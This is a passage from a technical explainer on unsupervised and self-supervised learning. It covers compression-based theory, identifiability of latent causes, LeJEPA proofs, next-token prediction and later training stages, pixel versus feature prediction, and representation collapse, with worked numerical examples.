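Sutskever considered distribution matching too artificial to explain ordinary unsupervised learning, so he turned to compression. Any model that predicts data can also compress it, because an item the model gave probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits. A word predicted with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit. This length is the −log p loss measured in bits, so lowering the loss is the same as shortening the file.

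Let X be a large unlabelled dataset and Y the labelled dataset for the task people care about. Suppose that, compressed separately, X takes 900 megabytes and Y takes 100, but a good compressor can fit both together into 960. The 40 megabytes saved come from structure the two datasets share. For instance, if X contains thousands of ordinary mammograms, their patterns of normal tissue also help to describe the mammograms in Y.

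Sutskever then defined success in terms of regret, which is how much better a learner could have predicted Y by making better use of X. A learner with low regret has already obtained nearly all the help it could get from X.

Kolmogorov complexity gives the ideal compressor, which has essentially no regret. K(X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs X. No ordinary compressor can beat it by more than a fixed amount, because a decompressor together with its compressed file is a program that outputs X. The conditional version, K(Y|X), is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can read all of X. Sutskever proposed this as the formal solution to unsupervised learning.

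A neural network can't easily take an enormous dataset as its input, but a theorem offers a way round this:

K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + a small logarithmic term

Compressing the two datasets together is therefore almost as good as compressing Y with access to X. Training one network to predict all the data is a form of joint compression. Sutskever regards gradient descent on a large network as a practical but imperfect search for short programs, and he expects larger networks to come closer to the ideal.

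### How pretraining fits in

*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post about the talk, applies the idea to a network that learns a representation from X, after which a readout is trained on Y. If the images in Y are given, only their labels need describing. A program that can read X then needs code for the training procedure, the readout's parameters, and corrections for labels that the readout predicts badly. It need not store the network's parameters, because it can recreate them by training on X.

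Suppose Y has 100,000 mammograms, half of them with tumours. Storing the labels directly takes 100,000 bits. If the training code takes 20,000 bits, the readout 10,000 and the corrections 0.3 bits per label, the total is 60,000 bits. Without X, the program would need another way to describe a good classifier, and storing a million-parameter network directly would take 16 million bits.

The compression account connects to the supervised bound through the weights P(h), which may depend on anything except the labelled examples, including a network trained on separate unlabelled data. Once pretraining has fixed that network, the candidate functions are the possible readouts, and only the readout's 10,000 bits count towards the bound. With 100,000 labelled examples, the gap between training and test error is then at most about 0.19, whereas the bound for the full network would be meaningless.

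Pretraining can therefore reduce the number of labels needed to trust a classifier. But the argument doesn't guarantee that any readout will have a low training error. If the representation has discarded the small details that distinguish a tumour from dense tissue, every readout will perform badly on the training data, and the bound implies only that it will perform equally badly on new patients.

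### Limits of the compression account

K(Y|X) is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for every pair of datasets. Any working compressor gives an upper limit on it, but nobody can generally rule out a much shorter description. So engineers can show that one method compresses better than another, but they can't measure how far either is from the ideal. Sutskever's standard also ignores running time, as the blog post points out, and the shortest program might take too long to run to be usable.

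Low regret also does not mean that the unlabelled data were useful. If every pixel in X is random noise, even the best possible learner gets no help from X, yet it has no regret. The same is roughly true if X is a collection of birdsong and Y is a set of mammograms. The theory describes how to make full use of any information in X that helps with Y, but someone still has to collect data that contain such information.

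Another limit is that Y, which stands for a whole dataset, includes the labels. The theory explains how unlabelled data can help a learner that also has labelled data, but not how to get diagnoses from images alone.

Sutskever also acknowledged that compression does not explain why simple readouts often work so well on learned representations. A compressed file contains all the information in the original, but usually in a form that no simple readout could use. To explain why simple readouts work, a theory has to describe how the representation relates to whatever produced the data.

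### Different causes, identical data

A picture depends on causes such as an object's position and the brightness of the light. These causes are called latent variables because the dataset contains the picture but not their values. Latent variables are identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to determine the true ones.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates the idea with two coins. The first is a real coin. Enough tosses reveal its probability of heads, so that probability is identifiable. The second is simulated by a computer, which draws a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and reports heads if the number is not negative. The chance of heads depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a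 mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so you can't tell these two settings apart, however many times you toss the coin.

The same thing happens with pictures. Suppose position z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent, and each has a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u and v each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. So u and v are also two independent standard Gaussians. The cloud of points (z₁, z₂) is round, so rotating it doesn't change its distribution.

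In a second imagined world, u and v are the real causes. The camera there converts them back into a position and a brightness, then takes the same picture as before. Both worlds produce the same pictures in the same proportions. In the first world, position and brightness vary separately, while in the second, a change in either u or v alters both position and brightness. A learner that has only the pictures cannot tell which world they came from, but a few pictures with known positions would be enough to decide.

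Statisticians solved one important case of this problem decades ago. If the causes are not Gaussian and the data are simple weighted sums of them, independent component analysis (ICA) can find the original causes, apart from their order and scale. This works because non-Gaussian distributions are not round, so rotating them changes their shape. For example, two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and a 45-degree turn makes the square a diamond, a change that would be visible in the data.

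Cameras do not produce simple weighted sums, however. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999), Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that if the process turning causes into data can be any nonlinear function, there are always infinitely many solutions. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that works even for the square. It leaves every point more than 0.9 from the centre in place and turns the rest by an angle that grows towards the centre. Points 0.45 from the centre turn by about 93 degrees. Turning a ring does not change how densely the points fill it, so the square remains evenly filled and the new coordinates are still independent, even though they are mixtures of the old ones.

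### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) generalized these examples in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers varies with only one of the true causes. The paper proves that any two or more independent causes with a probability density can be converted, in infinitely many ways, into new causes that have exactly the same distribution, with every new cause depending on every old one almost everywhere. The old causes and the new ones could each have produced the same data. A representation that is disentangled for one set of causes is entangled for the other, and it is impossible to tell from the data which set is real.

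The rotation example extends to other continuous variables because any of them can be made Gaussian by stretching and squeezing its scale. One can convert each cause into a Gaussian, rotate them all together, and then undo the stretching. This leaves the distribution unchanged but mixes the causes.

More unlabelled data would not help, because the uncertainty stays the same size however large the dataset gets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where uncertainty shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows and simple methods such as nearest neighbours approach the best possible accuracy.

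The theorem rules out only a method that recovers the causes in every possible world from single, unrelated observations, so it does not show that unsupervised learning in general is impossible. Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that an inductive bias could exploit, if the bias matches the data. The theorem also concerns only the recovery of causes, and a language model can be useful without satisfying any definition of disentanglement.

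### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods had such a bias in practice. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, in which one network turns an image into a short list of numbers (ten in this study) and another reconstructs the image from them. Each variant added its own penalty to make the numbers more independent of one another.

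The team used seven datasets of simple images, such as coloured shapes and toy cars, whose true causes they knew. They tried six penalty strengths for each method and trained every combination from 50 random starting points, which produced more than 12,000 models. They then scored the models on six measures of disentanglement. All six measures required the true causes, so a practitioner with only unlabelled images could not have calculated the scores.

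The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Because of this randomness, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Successful runs are also hard to recognise without labels. The team tried several label-free indicators, including how accurately a model reconstructed its images, and found no clear relationship with disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on a dataset with known causes and using them on another dataset. The resulting model was at least as good as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, compared with about 50% expected by chance. When the dataset stayed the same and only the starting point changed, the figure was 80.7%. When both the dataset and the measure of disentanglement changed, it fell to 54.9%.

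A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions. The experiments covered one family of methods on simple images, all with the same network design, so they can't show how today's much larger systems would do. But they do show that the theorem's ambiguity arises in practice. Models trained on the same data with the same loss learned different representations, and picking the best one required labels.

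Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of labels needed for a later task. The team warned against reading much into this, since few of their models were well disentangled. Still, recovering the causes may matter less for ordinary classification than many researchers had assumed.

### How time breaks the tie

The impossibility theorem applies to single observations with no connection between them. Video supplies more, because each frame is related to the next.

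In the example of position and brightness, suppose that position changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, while brightness flickers, with a correlation of only 0.1. Position and brightness do not predict each other from one frame to the next, but the rotated causes do, because the covariance between u in one frame and v in the next is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. A learner with pairs of consecutive frames can therefore reject the rotation. If both correlations were 0.9, the covariance would be zero and the rotation would again be undetectable.

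*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) generalised this idea. Each observation comes with extra information, such as the previous frame, the time of recording or the sound that went with an image. The causes must be independent of one another given this extra information. A network learns to tell real pairs of observation and extra information from shuffled pairs. Under the right conditions, the features it learns are the original causes, except that their order may differ and their scales may be stretched.

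The most demanding condition is that the extra information must affect the causes strongly and in varied ways. For n causes, it must take at least 2n + 1 suitably different values, so ten causes need at least 21. Gaussian causes that change steadily over time are too simple to meet this condition, and related methods recover such simple causes only as linear mixtures of one another. The extra information can be a class label, so labels are one of several ways to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well.

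### The 2026 proof for LeJEPA

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the representation of one observation from that of a related one. LeJEPA is a JEPA that gives related observations similar representations while keeping the overall distribution of representations Gaussian. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves when this method recovers the latent variables, with proofs checked by the program Lean.

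They assume N independent standard Gaussian causes z. Each observation has a partner, such as the next frame of a video, whose causes are

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between partners. An unknown nonlinear process, such as a camera, turns the causes into images. Let h(z) be the representation that the network ends up giving to the image with causes z. Training minimises the average squared distance between h(z) and h(z′), on the condition that h(z) also has a standard Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues proved that this distance can't be smaller than 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it reaches this minimum only if h(z) is a rotation or reflection of z.

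Nonlinear functions of the causes change more between partners than linear ones do. Each number in the representation is the sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has a correlation of ρ between partners, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. A purely linear number contributes 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 to the loss. If a fifth of its variance were quadratic, the correlation would fall to 0.882 and the contribution would rise to 0.236. The loss is therefore lowest when every number is purely linear.

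The swirl that Ghosh and colleagues used shows why the Gaussian condition would not be enough by itself. Klindt and colleagues applied a similar swirl to round Gaussian data, and the distribution was unchanged. But the swirl moved partners farther apart, so the part of the loss that compares partners could detect it.

They also proved a converse. Among all worlds with independent causes, additive noise and the same distribution for both partners, Gaussian causes are the only ones for which the best representation must be a linear function of the causes. For other distributions, the slowest-changing feature of a cause still increases with the cause, but not linearly.

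The Gaussian condition matters in practice too. In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear readout recovered more than 99.9% of the variance of up to 2,048 latent variables. In another experiment, networks learned from images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles came from a Gaussian distribution, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the representation. When the arm moved toward goals instead, the figure never exceeded 50%. These movements broke several assumptions at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the shape of the distribution. With the best spacing between frames, a linear readout of the representation still recovered about 80% of the variance in each joint angle.

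The theory still limits the error if training only approximately reaches its minimum. It is harder to know whether the causes of real photographs are close to Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues argue that many important causes are sums of smaller influences, which tend towards a Gaussian, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify this from the observations alone.

### Why the proof and the impossibility theorem agree

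The LeJEPA proof recovers causes without labels, but it is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues because it uses more data and assumes more about the world. The theorem is about single images. LeJEPA has pairs, and someone or something has to ensure that the two images in a pair have similar causes. Klindt and colleagues also fix both the distribution of the causes and how they change between the two images in a pair, whereas the theorem covers every distribution of independent causes and every way of turning them into data.

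The conclusion is also weaker, because LeJEPA recovers the causes only up to a rotation, which is what made position and brightness indistinguishable in the earlier example. A LeJEPA network can reach the minimum by representing u and v instead of z₁ and z₂, so its representation can still be entangled by the standard of Locatello and colleagues.

Gaussian causes are the one case where linear ICA fails but the one case where LeJEPA works, because the two methods are meant to remove different distortions. ICA is meant to remove the rotation, which is possible only if the distribution isn't round. The LeJEPA proof is about removing the curvature and allows a rotation to remain.

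Even the uniqueness of the Gaussian depends on the assumed geometry. Some causes, such as the direction from which a camera views an object, lie on a sphere instead of a straight scale. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) proved that if such causes are spread evenly over a sphere, and training pushes the representations towards the same even spread, the best representation again recovers the causes up to a rotation or reflection. In their experiments, training towards a distribution with the wrong geometry distorted the representation. An engineer may therefore need to know what kind of causes the data have before choosing the loss.

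### When the remaining rotation matters

A rotation is harmless for many purposes. A linear readout trained on enough labels can undo it, since position is (u + v)/√2. Klindt and colleagues also proved that planning is unaffected if the planning objective does not change under rotation. For example, a robot that tries to minimise the distance between its current state and a goal chooses the same actions with or without the rotation, because rotations preserve distances.

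Mixing causes in a representation matters when someone wants to change one cause and leave the others alone. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a nearby knife. If one number in the robot's representation mixes the positions of both, adjusting that number for the cup also shifts the knife.

A round Gaussian distribution looks the same from every angle, so measuring the distribution of the representations cannot reveal the rotation. Zheng and colleagues look at which parts of the observation each cause affects. Suppose position affects 30 measurements and colour affects 20 others, making 50 dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each of the new variables affects all 50 measurements, and the total rises to 100. Their method searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. They proved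 that this recovers the causes, except for their order and signs, provided that no two causes affect exactly the same set of measurements and that the effects do not happen to cancel out. The method needs no labels and can be applied to a trained network.

The condition on the measurements is milder than earlier ones, but it can fail. A measurement counts as affected if the cause changes it in a non-negligible share of situations. If the cup and the knife could each appear anywhere in the picture, over time both would affect every pixel, and counting affected pixels could not separate them. The method would need measurements that the two objects affect differently.

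Actions are another possible source of information. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) notes that accurate prediction does not in general recover the causes behind what a model observes. It gives conditions under which a JEPA that also receives the actions taken can recover each cause separately. If a robot pushes the cup and leaves the knife alone, their positions no longer change in the same way.

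## Predicting hidden words and pixels

Self-supervised learning, which trains a model to predict a hidden part of the data from the rest, has worked extremely well on text. It also works on images and video, but less efficiently, and researchers disagree about whether models should predict raw pixels.

### Next-word prediction

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly speaking it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The network computes a score s for each word in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

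pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

The loss is −ln p, as it was for the mammogram classifier, but p is now the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. If p is 0.2, the loss is 1.61.

The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the actual one, which is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for all the others. Suppose a text begins "The radiologist studied the", and the model has only three words to choose from. It gives "mammogram" a probability of 0.2, "book" 0.5 and "menu" 0.3, and the next word is "mammogram". The slopes are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting half of each slope from its score raises the probability of "mammogram" to 0.32 and lowers the loss to 1.15. In a real network, training can't change the scores directly, so backpropagation uses their slopes to calculate a slope for each weight that produced the scores.

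Every word after the first is a target, so a 1,000-word article supplies 999 predictions. The network is built so that no word can influence its own prediction, since otherwise the model could reduce the loss to zero by copying each word.

Often several continuations are reasonable. If "left" and "right" follow a phrase equally often, the average loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 0.5. That minimum is 0.69, not zero, even though the probabilities are correct. The model never has to produce a word halfway between "left" and "right".

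### What the loss rewards

Many kinds of knowledge help a model predict words. A model that has learned English grammar will favour "were" over "was" after "The scans of the second patient". To continue "The capital of Australia is", it needs to know that the capital is Canberra. To continue "Seventeen patients came and five went home, which left", it needs to subtract. A general procedure for subtraction lowers the loss on far more sentences than a memorised list of sums does.

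However, some of this knowledge lowers the average loss far more than the rest. A fact that raises the probability of one word from 0.01 to 0.9 lowers the loss on that word by 4.5. If the word comes up once in a million words, the average loss falls by only 0.0000045. Networks therefore tend to learn common patterns first, and learning rare facts and difficult inferences takes a large network and a lot of text.

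Such a simple task can teach a network something abstract, which was far from obvious in 2017. That year, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took a month on four graphics processors. They then looked for units that were useful for classifying reviews and found one, among 4,096, that tracked whether the writer was pleased. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. When the team set the unit to its positive or negative value, the network generated reviews with the matching tone.

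The network was trained without sentiment labels, but keeping track of a reviewer's mood improves its predictions, because a reviewer who is annoyed in the first sentence will probably still be annoyed in the third. On a standard set of film-review sentences, a readout from the network matched earlier baselines with as few as a dozen labelled examples and beat all previous results with a few hundred.

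The network was much less useful outside product reviews. On reviews of local businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With the full dataset it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier based on short word sequences. In a test built from descriptions of pictures, the network also did poorly at judging whether two sentences had related meanings. Radford and colleagues suspected that this was because it had been trained only on reviews.

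### What these models do now, and what else trains them

Nine years later, models pretrained on much broader data do research mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The model also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model can work for days on loosely specified engineering tasks and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents.

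Pretraining alone does not produce such systems. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a question, perhaps with more questions, instead of answering it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes the usual order:

| Stage | Training material | Source of the target or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A very large body of text | The next token in the text |
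| Supervised fine-tuning | Instructions paired with good responses | The example responses |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of the model's own answers | People, or a network trained to predict their preferences |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Attempts at tasks such as mathematics and programming | A program that checks the result |

Preference tuning has two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a reward model on people's comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both need people's judgements or a substitute for them. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the labellers in an influential early study were a narrow group.

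The companies confirm that they use such feedback but give little detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the slightly earlier Claude Fable 5.1 mentions crowd workers who help improve the company's models by choosing between responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's reasoning models learn by reinforcement to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The headline scores measure the finished systems, so they don't show how much each stage contributed. The sentiment neuron is a smaller achievement but a cleaner test, because its network had learned only from prediction.

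The later stages also bear on a well-known argument that language models could never work reliably. In a 2025 talk, LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, the formula gives 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. Yet current models complete tasks that take far more than 10,000 tokens. The formula treats every error as permanent, but a model that has learned to notice its mistakes can correct them.

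### Does success on text count?

LeCun (2026) accepts in his April lecture slides, *World Models*, that prediction "works great" for text and other sequences of discrete symbols. But he describes language as simple and the real world as messy, and points out that people produced the text.

Someone who describes a scene in a sentence has already divided it into objects, decided which of them matter and named them. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between words and pixels with the word "cat", which stands for an animal with fur and whiskers. A single pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky.

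Text can even contain the labels. A medical article might describe a mammogram and then report that a biopsy found cancer. A model that learns to predict the biopsy result from the description is learning to diagnose, although no one prepared the article for that purpose. The diagnosis is one more part of the data, as in Love and Jones's model. Anthropic's training data also include text generated by other models, which can pass on the effects of any human feedback those models received.

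Next-word prediction is still not supervised learning in the usual sense, because human choices shape unlabelled photographs too. Language models show that a machine can learn a huge range of skills without labels for each one. Their success doesn't show whether a machine could form the same concepts from raw images and sound, without people first describing the world in words.

### Why squared error makes pictures blurry

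A language model can list a probability for every word in its vocabulary, but no model can do this for every picture, because even a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2^1024 possible versions. A simpler approach is to predict one picture and add up the squared errors of its pixels.

Suppose a white ball on a black background is about to roll left or right, with equal probability. White has a brightness of 1 and black of 0, and to keep things simple the ball will fill exactly one pixel, on the left or on the right. If the model predicts a brightness of a for the left pixel, its expected squared error there is

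½(1 − a)² + ½a²

The slope of this expression is 2a − 1, so the error is lowest at a = 0.5. The same is true for the right pixel. The best prediction is therefore a half-bright ball in both places, a picture that can never occur, with an expected error of 0.25 per pixel, or 0.5 in total. A model that always predicts a sharp ball on the left is correct half the time, but its expected error is higher, at 1, because its error is 0 when it is correct and 2 when it is wrong.

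The same thing happens with any loss based on squared error, because the average of the possible outcomes minimises it. More data or a larger network would only bring the prediction closer to that average. LeCun's slides illustrate the problem with blurry video predictions from two 2016 papers, one of which he co-wrote.

### Ways to avoid the blur

One remedy is to give the model an extra input, a latent variable that encodes which way the ball went. If the variable is "left", the best prediction is a sharp ball on the left. During training, another network can infer this variable from the real next frame, and at test time the system can draw it at random. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes video models that work like this. Engineers have to limit how much information the variable carries, because otherwise it could contain the whole next frame and leave nothing to predict.

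Diffusion models, the basis of many image generators, use random noise to select one of many possible outcomes. Training adds noise to a picture, and the network learns to recover the original, typically by minimizing squared error. To create a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps.

The ball shows how this avoids the blur. Suppose that in the noisy picture the left pixel is brighter than the right one by d, and that the noise in each pixel is independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ. The probability that the ball really went left is

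1 / (1 + e^(−d/σ²))

and this is also the best prediction for the brightness of the left pixel. With d = 0.5 and heavy noise (σ = 2), the prediction is 0.53, almost the same blur as before. With σ = 0.5 it is 0.88, and with σ = 0.3 it is above 0.99. An accidental difference in the starting noise can thus tip the process towards one side, and later steps sharpen the choice until only one ball remains.

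Next-pixel prediction treats an image like text. The model predicts a probability for every possible colour of the first pixel, then of the second pixel given the first, and so on. For the ball, it gives white and black a probability of 0.5 each on the left. The left pixel then determines the right one. The model therefore assigns probability only to the two real outcomes, and the loss for the whole picture is 0.69, the same as for "left" and "right" in a sentence.

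Next-pixel prediction takes a lot of computation. An image of 128 by 128 pixels requires 16,384 predictions, most of them about details that hardly matter for recognising the subject. Yan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a series of these models on images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. They found that the best balance between training data and network size was over 400 pixels per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for text.

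Yan and colleagues then estimated that next-pixel prediction would need about 10^24 arithmetic operations to reach 80% accuracy on ImageNet with a simple readout. Established methods reach a comparable accuracy with between 2 × 10^20 and 5 × 10^20 operations, at least 2,000 times fewer. The researchers expect next-pixel prediction to become practical within five years if computing budgets keep growing four- to fivefold a year. One of their forecasts was very close, with a predicted accuracy of 46.39% and an actual one of 46.41%. But that test used only 3.5 × 10^20 operations, and the main forecast is for nearly 3,000 times as many.

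Accuracy on ImageNet also improved little when the image size increased from 32 by 32 pixels to 64 by 64, although the model's completions of half-hidden pictures clearly improved. Producing a good picture takes more detail than naming what is in it, so a model trained to predict every pixel uses much of its training on details a classifier doesn't need.

### Masked autoencoders

Masked autoencoders are trained to fill in missing parts of images. The software divides an image into square patches and removes about 75% of them at random. One network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into a representation. A smaller network, the decoder, uses it to predict the missing pixels. The reconstructions are blurry, but this is acceptable because the purpose is to learn the representation. After training, engineers usually discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

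The idea came from work on language. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned by predicting about 15% of the words in a text from the words on both sides. Images need a much larger share hidden because neighbouring patches are so alike that the network could fill in a few missing ones by extending nearby colours and edges.

*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that hiding 75% of patches individually still allowed too much copying. Hiding blocks of two by two patches instead raised ImageNet accuracy by 19 points, measured by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours in the representation. Blocks of eight by eight gave poor results because their contents were unpredictable.

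A weak decoder caused another problem. In the original design, the most useful features appeared around the 20th of the encoder's 32 layers. Yang and colleagues suspected that the later layers were reproducing fine detail, which the decoder was meant to do. Deepening the decoder from 8 layers to 32 raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%, but making it both deep and wide worsened the representation.

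Their full system, Pixio, learned from 2 billion web images. They compared it with DINOv3, a leading system trained to predict learned features instead of pixels. With both encoders frozen, a readout for judging distances in indoor photographs had a typical error of 0.27 metres with Pixio and 0.32 metres with DINOv3. Pixio also did slightly better on a set of robot-control tasks (78.4% against 75.3%) and about as well at dividing images into labelled regions. It did worse on ImageNet classification with a simple readout, though that test somewhat favours DINOv3 because repeated copies of ImageNet pictures made up about a tenth of DINOv3's training data.

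The choice of training pictures mattered a lot, even without labels. The same design reached 77.2% nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet when trained on ImageNet's own photographs, compared with 59.5% when trained on the web images. But the web images gave better results on depth and segmentation. The team had prepared the web images by reducing the number of pictures that were easy to reconstruct, such as product photographs, and filtering out pages of text.

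### The dispute over predicting raw data

In 2026, LeCun advised other researchers to "abandon generative models", his term for models that predict the data themselves. He argues that the world is only partly predictable and that such models have to account for every detail, including noise that no one could predict or would want to. A model that predicts a more abstract representation can leave those details out. A robot clearing a table needs the position of a glass, but usually not the exact pattern of reflections on it.

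The best evidence against him comes from systems that generate pictures. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) took Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro and mixed a small amount of vision data into its usual training. The resulting model, Vision Banana, answers questions about a picture by drawing a new one. When asked to find a skateboard, for instance, it paints the skateboard pure yellow, and ordinary software then picks out the yellow pixels.

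Vision Banana beat several specialist systems on benchmarks whose training data none of them had used. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, its average overlap between predicted and true regions was 69.9%, compared with 65.2% for the segmentation system SAM 3. It was also slightly better at judging distances than the specialist Depth Anything 3. A model can evidently learn a great deal about objects and space by learning to generate images, which is hard to reconcile with the view that generative training doesn't work for images.

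Vision Banana is weaker evidence for learning without labels. Its extra training used annotations made by other models and scenes from rendering software, where the correct depth is known. The underlying generator follows written requests, so it must also have learned from images paired with text. Gabeur and colleagues report that a system trained specifically for Cityscapes reaches 84.2%, well above either general model.

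Video generators have shown some ability to solve problems they weren't trained for. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on 62 visual tasks, with 12 attempts at each. A language model rewrites the instructions before Veo receives them, and it probably supplied the solution to some tasks. The researchers gave several key tasks to a language model alone, and it could not reliably solve them from the image. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and also found some promise. However, the model often failed when the relevant object was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

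The evidence for LeCun's position is stronger on efficiency. One example is the computation that next-pixel prediction requires. Another is *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (October 2026), which directly compared video models built on different learned representations, all equally good at reconstructing the original frames. The models produced more realistic frames when their representations had been trained by predicting latent features rather than pixels, and the advantage was largest when the system had only two steps to remove the noise. On one measure of whole clips, a third method was slightly better than either.

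These models still used diffusion to generate the next frames and a decoder to turn them back into pixels. The result therefore supports learning to predict features, as LeCun recommends, but not abandoning generation. His broader evidence, that AI can pass a bar exam but can't clear a dinner table, is even harder to interpret, because robots also differ from language models in their bodies, their training data and the consequences of their mistakes. The evidence no longer supports the old claim that generative prediction fails on images. Predicting features might still teach a machine the same things with much less computation, provided the features don't become so simple that predicting them is trivial.

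## Predicting learned features and preventing collapse

A model that predicts features instead of pixels produces its own targets as it learns, so it can lower its loss by making those targets trivially easy to predict. Much of the research on this approach is about how to prevent this.

### Joint-embedding prediction

The method starts with two related views of the same thing, such as two crops of one mammogram, two moments in a video, or the visible and hidden parts of a picture. An encoder turns each view into a representation, also known as an embedding. Training then reduces the distance between the two representations:

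loss = ‖z − z′‖²

Here z and z′ are the two lists of numbers, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. If one view lacks information that the other contains, a second network, the predictor, first estimates z′ from z. These designs are the JEPAs introduced earlier, although some, such as LeJEPA, have no predictor.

The choice of views affects what information the network keeps. If an engineer pairs each mammogram with a brighter copy of itself, the network can lower its loss by ignoring brightness. If the engineer hides part of a video and trains the network to predict it, the network can lower its loss by representing the path of a moving ball, which the visible part helps to predict, but not by representing the random flicker in the hidden part.

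### Why the loss collapses

Suppose the encoder extracts one feature from each crop of a mammogram, with values of 3 and 1, and multiplies it by a final weight c. The loss is

(3c − c)² = 4c²

With c = 1 the loss is 4. Halving c halves both representations and cuts the loss to a quarter, even though the encoder has learned nothing new about mammograms. Gradient descent will keep shrinking c. The slope is 8c, so with a step size of 0.05 each step multiplies c by 0.6, and after ten steps c is about 0.006. At c = 0 every image has the same representation and the loss is zero.

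This failure is called collapse. Adding a predictor doesn't rule it out, because the predictor can learn to output the same constant. Pixel prediction avoids the problem because the data fix the target, and a model that outputs a constant will get most pixels wrong.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the representations still vary but only in a few directions. For example, a representation might contain a thousand numbers that all rise and fall with the image's brightness, which would make it of little use for finding tumours.

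### Negative examples

Contrastive learning prevents collapse by also comparing each view with views of other images, called negatives. The network must pick a view's true partner from several candidates. It computes a similarity score for each candidate and turns the scores into probabilities, as a language model does for words. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the true partner.

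With one true partner and three negatives, a collapsed network gives all four candidates the same score, so p is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the true partner scores 3 points higher than each negative, p rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14, so a constant output no longer has the lowest loss.

One drawback is that some negatives are not really different. Two patients may have equally dense breasts, but the loss still pushes their mammograms apart. The method also compares every image in a batch with every other, so doubling the batch size quadruples the number of comparisons.

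### Slow teachers and blocked gradients

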